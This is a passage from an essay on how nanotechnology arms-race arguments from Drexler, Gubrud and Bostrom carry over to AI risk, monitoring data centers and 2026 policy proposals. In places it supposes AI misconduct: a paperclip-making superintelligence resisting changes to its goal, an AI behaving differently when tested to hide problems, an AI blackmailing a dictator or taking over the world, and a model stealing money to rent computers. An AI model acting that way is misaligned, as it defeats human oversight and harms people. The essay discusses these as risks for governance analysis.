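Nick Bostrom took up the same problem in a more academic paper. He presented an early version at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. In the published version, he thanked Gubrud, Freitas, Treder and Hanson for comments and Joy for discussions, and he cited Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI. The nanotechnology arguments reached the later study of AI risk partly through this paper.

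In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He ranked the sudden disasters roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. The first six, in order, were deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of the computer simulation we live in (in case the world is one), a badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered disease and an accident with gray goo. He offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion, and said it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25%.

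He put nanotechnology first because, like Drexler, he thought dangerous replicators would probably come before any defense against them. He added that Gubrud's two kinds of instability could still cause a war after defenses against small attacks were in place. He also repeated Gubrud's call for an "integrated international security system" almost word for word.

Bostrom was more willing than Gubrud to support the use of force. He imagined a situation in which a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, and most of the research was public, so other laboratories would soon catch up. Responsible countries would agree to limit and monitor the use of assemblers until defenses were ready. They would pressure any country that refused to join, and attack it if pressure failed. Bostrom argued that going ahead without adequate regulation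 would itself count as aggression. He thought the attack should be no larger than necessary and that the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people.

Bostrom's conclusion is hard to avoid given his assumptions, but governments would seldom know that those assumptions were true. Drexler had argued that inspectors could not reliably find assembler projects, and a country that expected an attack would have good reason to hide its laboratory or finish sooner. A year after Bostrom's paper appeared, the United States led an invasion of Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

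Bostrom's more lasting proposal was "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He thought a perfect ban on a profitable technology was probably impossible, and that even one breach could be fatal if the ban covered self-replicating machines. But governments and funders can often affect which of two technologies comes first. They could fund vaccines and sensors before research that would mostly help attackers. This is more practical than relinquishment because partial success still helps. It works less well for a general tool such as an assembler, which would build both weapons and the defenses against them.

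### Which should come first?

Bostrom applied the same idea to superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. In 2002 he argued that it would speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous period before defenses were ready. That seems right but incomplete, because the same AI could also help people design replicators, so the dangerous period might begin sooner as well as end sooner.

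In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom gave the simplest version of the argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. He reasoned that people will probably have to face the risk of superintelligence eventually. If it comes first and goes well, it can protect them from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

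Whether it is better to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology depends on how much a delay would improve the chance of surviving superintelligence. Suppose people have a 70% chance of surviving nanotechnology and a 50% chance of surviving superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, their overall chance is 50%. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both, so the chance is 35%. But if researchers use the extra years to raise the chance of surviving superintelligence to 80%, the overall chance with nanotechnology first becomes 56%, and waiting is better. Bostrom's calls for "great care" and for development "as soon as possible" therefore conflict, and he does not say in his paper how much delay greater care would justify.

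The argument also holds only if nanotechnology is fairly close. If it is many decades away, hurrying AI gives people little protection and might even bring nanotechnology closer, since Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop molecular manufacturing, along with weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. Whoever controlled the AI, or the AI itself if nobody did, would then be in the position of Drexler's leading force. Bostrom used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

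Bostrom (2009) still listed molecular nanotechnology among the gravest risks of the century, but by then the argument about arms races no longer depended on assemblers. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that people might choose to slow or restrict AI because of its dangers. Shulman (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, answered that a lead in AI might bring an overwhelming military advantage, so an arms race could push states to speed up AI development instead.

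### A machine that may have its own aims

In a nanotechnology race, the main question is who owns the machines. In January 2015 Drexler spoke to two people from Open Philanthropy, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler said that nanotechnology had no technical safety research program like the one for AI. He did not think it needed one in the same way, because factory machinery would not cause a large disaster by accident, and somebody would have to make a dangerous product on purpose.

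AI might cause a disaster that nobody intended. In Bostrom's 2003 example, well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the sole goal of making paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

This badly weakens the case for a leading force, because it is not enough for the right people to win. It also gives even a selfish government a reason to slow down. Suppose that rushing raises a country's chance of winning the race from 50% to 70%, but lowers its chance of keeping control of the AI from 90% to 60%. Its chance of winning with an AI it controls then falls from 45% to 42%. Rivals in a nanotechnology race have no comparable reason to hold back, since developing assemblers faster does not make them harder to control.

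If a government doesn't believe such numbers and thinks its engineers can control anything they build, it will see an ordinary arms race, and Gubrud's analysis will apply with little change. Two rivals who disagree about the danger are in a particularly bad position, because the less worried one determines how fast both move.

Joy's objection that an active shield might attack living things becomes stronger when applied to AI. A defensive AI could do the same, and unlike an assembler, it might also conceal the problem by behaving differently when tested.

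### Data centers are easier to find than assemblers

Drexler's best argument against a ban was that inspectors could not find microscopic replicators. The most capable AI systems of 2026, by contrast, come from data centers that can use hundreds of megawatts. These sites need power lines, cooling equipment and very large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. A government can see the sites by satellite and count much of what goes into them.

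Later developments have therefore weakened Yudkowsky's first premise from 2001. Perhaps some undiscovered program could have produced a powerful AI on the computers of that time, but the systems people learned to build needed vastly more computing power. If he had been right, controls on large sites would have been pointless. Gubrud's proposal for continuous monitoring suits AI better than it suited nanotechnology, at least while training requires so much equipment. Export controls are also more likely to work on chips than on scanning microscopes that a student could build for a science fair.

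This advantage may not last. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of ten each year, training that takes 500 megawatts today will take half a megawatt in three years. Inspectors could still find the newest and largest systems, but small companies would gradually become able to train systems as dangerous as earlier large ones.

Nanotechnology could end the advantage. In the 2015 conversation, Drexler estimated that it could reduce the power needed for the same computation by a factor of roughly a million, so the work of a 500-megawatt data center would take 500 watts. An agreement that relies on finding data centers would then have to include some control over nanofactories, but Open Philanthropy reports that Drexler saw no effective way under current policy to stop people from developing them independently.

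### Software is easier to copy than a factory

A nanofactory would need raw materials, cooling and a large supply of energy to copy itself, though Drexler estimated in 2015 that it could make the parts for another in only about 1,000 seconds. A trained AI system is a set of files, and copying files needs almost nothing. If the files fill a terabyte, copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours. Each copy still needs a computer to run on. Bostrom wrote that another artificial mind would cost almost nothing once the hardware was there to run it, and Gubrud likewise thought that only manufacturing would limit the number of such minds.

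The arguments about explosive growth are weaker for AI than for replicators, because a thief with one copy of a model and a few computers can't quickly turn them into a million computers. Countries will compete over chips and electricity, and the supply of both takes months or years to expand. A model that earned or stole money could rent more computers, but it would still be competing for a limited number of them.

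The arguments about theft and publication are stronger. Drexler's sealed laboratory would have kept the dangerous machines inside and let only information out, but with AI the information is the dangerous product. Joy's point that people can freely copy ideas but not uranium applies almost exactly to a trained model, and a company that publishes a model can't get the copies back. Bruns's open licenses would restrain attackers no better with AI than with nanotechnology.

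Phoenix and Treder's 2003 plan for a central authority over nanofactories works for some AI but not for the rest. When people use a model through a company's servers, the company can check each request, refuse dangerous ones and cut off a customer, much as the central authority would have done with designs. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, no one has that control. Copying also undermines Drexler's idea of having AI systems check one another, because running a thousand copies of one system is much cheaper than training three that are really different.

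### The proposals of 2026, and doubts about the comparison

Yudkowsky, who once planned to move his own project abroad to escape regulation, has come to hold a position close to Bostrom's of 2002, but about AI instead of assemblers. In *Time* magazine in 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to track the chips and be willing to destroy an illegal data center by airstrike. A data center may be easier to target than a hidden assembler laboratory, but attacking one is no less likely to start a war.

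The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would write relinquishment into law. Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The list of traits is meant to separate banned from permitted research in a field that advances in small steps, which Drexler thought nobody could do for nanotechnology. Reason magazine objected that the bill would make today's AI illegal. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which resembles Kurzweil's "fine-grained" relinquishment.

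Drexler's 1986 objection to local bans applies to both versions, since Chinese companies could continue. But American companies have the most capable systems, so an American halt would slow the whole field more than a halt in almost any other country. An American halt would work much better as part of an agreement with China.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed that some joint guardrails were needed. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that this appeared in no written statement. Even a written agreement would be hard to enforce, because a software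 change can remove the human operator, as Altmann accepted when he proposed a similar rule for armed robots. The incident channel might help keep a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but it does not address the reasons to build faster. Neither government has announced inspections of the kind Gubrud wanted.

Drexler has come to doubt much of this way of thinking. He told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that arms control was important but should not be the center of discussions about nanotechnology. He argued that if nanotechnology could provide cheap energy, clean water and materials, it would remove some of the reasons countries had for fighting, and it would be foolish to plan for conflicts that the technology was about to make obsolete. The same argument applies to AI if AI makes everyone much richer. However, it addresses disputes over resources better than it addresses the fear of attack,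 which Gubrud thought could start an arms race even between countries with nothing to quarrel about.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler also questioned whether AI would be a single agent with its own aims. He expected many separate services, each doing a limited task, and thought people could combine them and use some to check others, much as he had suggested in 1986. If he is right, AI is more like a nanofactory than Bostrom thought, and the main danger is again what its owners do with it. Companies now sell AI agents that work for hours with little supervision, which fits Bostrom's view better. Most of these agents still work on tasks that people have set, so it is not yet clear which view is right.

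Some people doubt that AI needs nanotechnology to be dangerous. Yudkowsky has often used molecular machines as an example of how a superintelligence could overpower humanity, and critics have replied that such machines may be extremely hard to develop. In the forum discussion *What if he just said "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing"?*, one participant suggests that an AI might begin by blackmailing the dictator of a small country into starting a research program. Another answers that an AI might take over the world before it had any nanotechnology. If so, evidence that assemblers are impossible would reassure people much less about AI than about gray goo.

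Some people still argue that AI should come first and solve the other problems. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that a superintelligence with the right goals could solve some of them, but says others will arrive before it does. The clearest example is reaching an agreement to share power, which is fairly easy while no country knows who will win the race. A country that already has a superintelligence has much less reason to sign.
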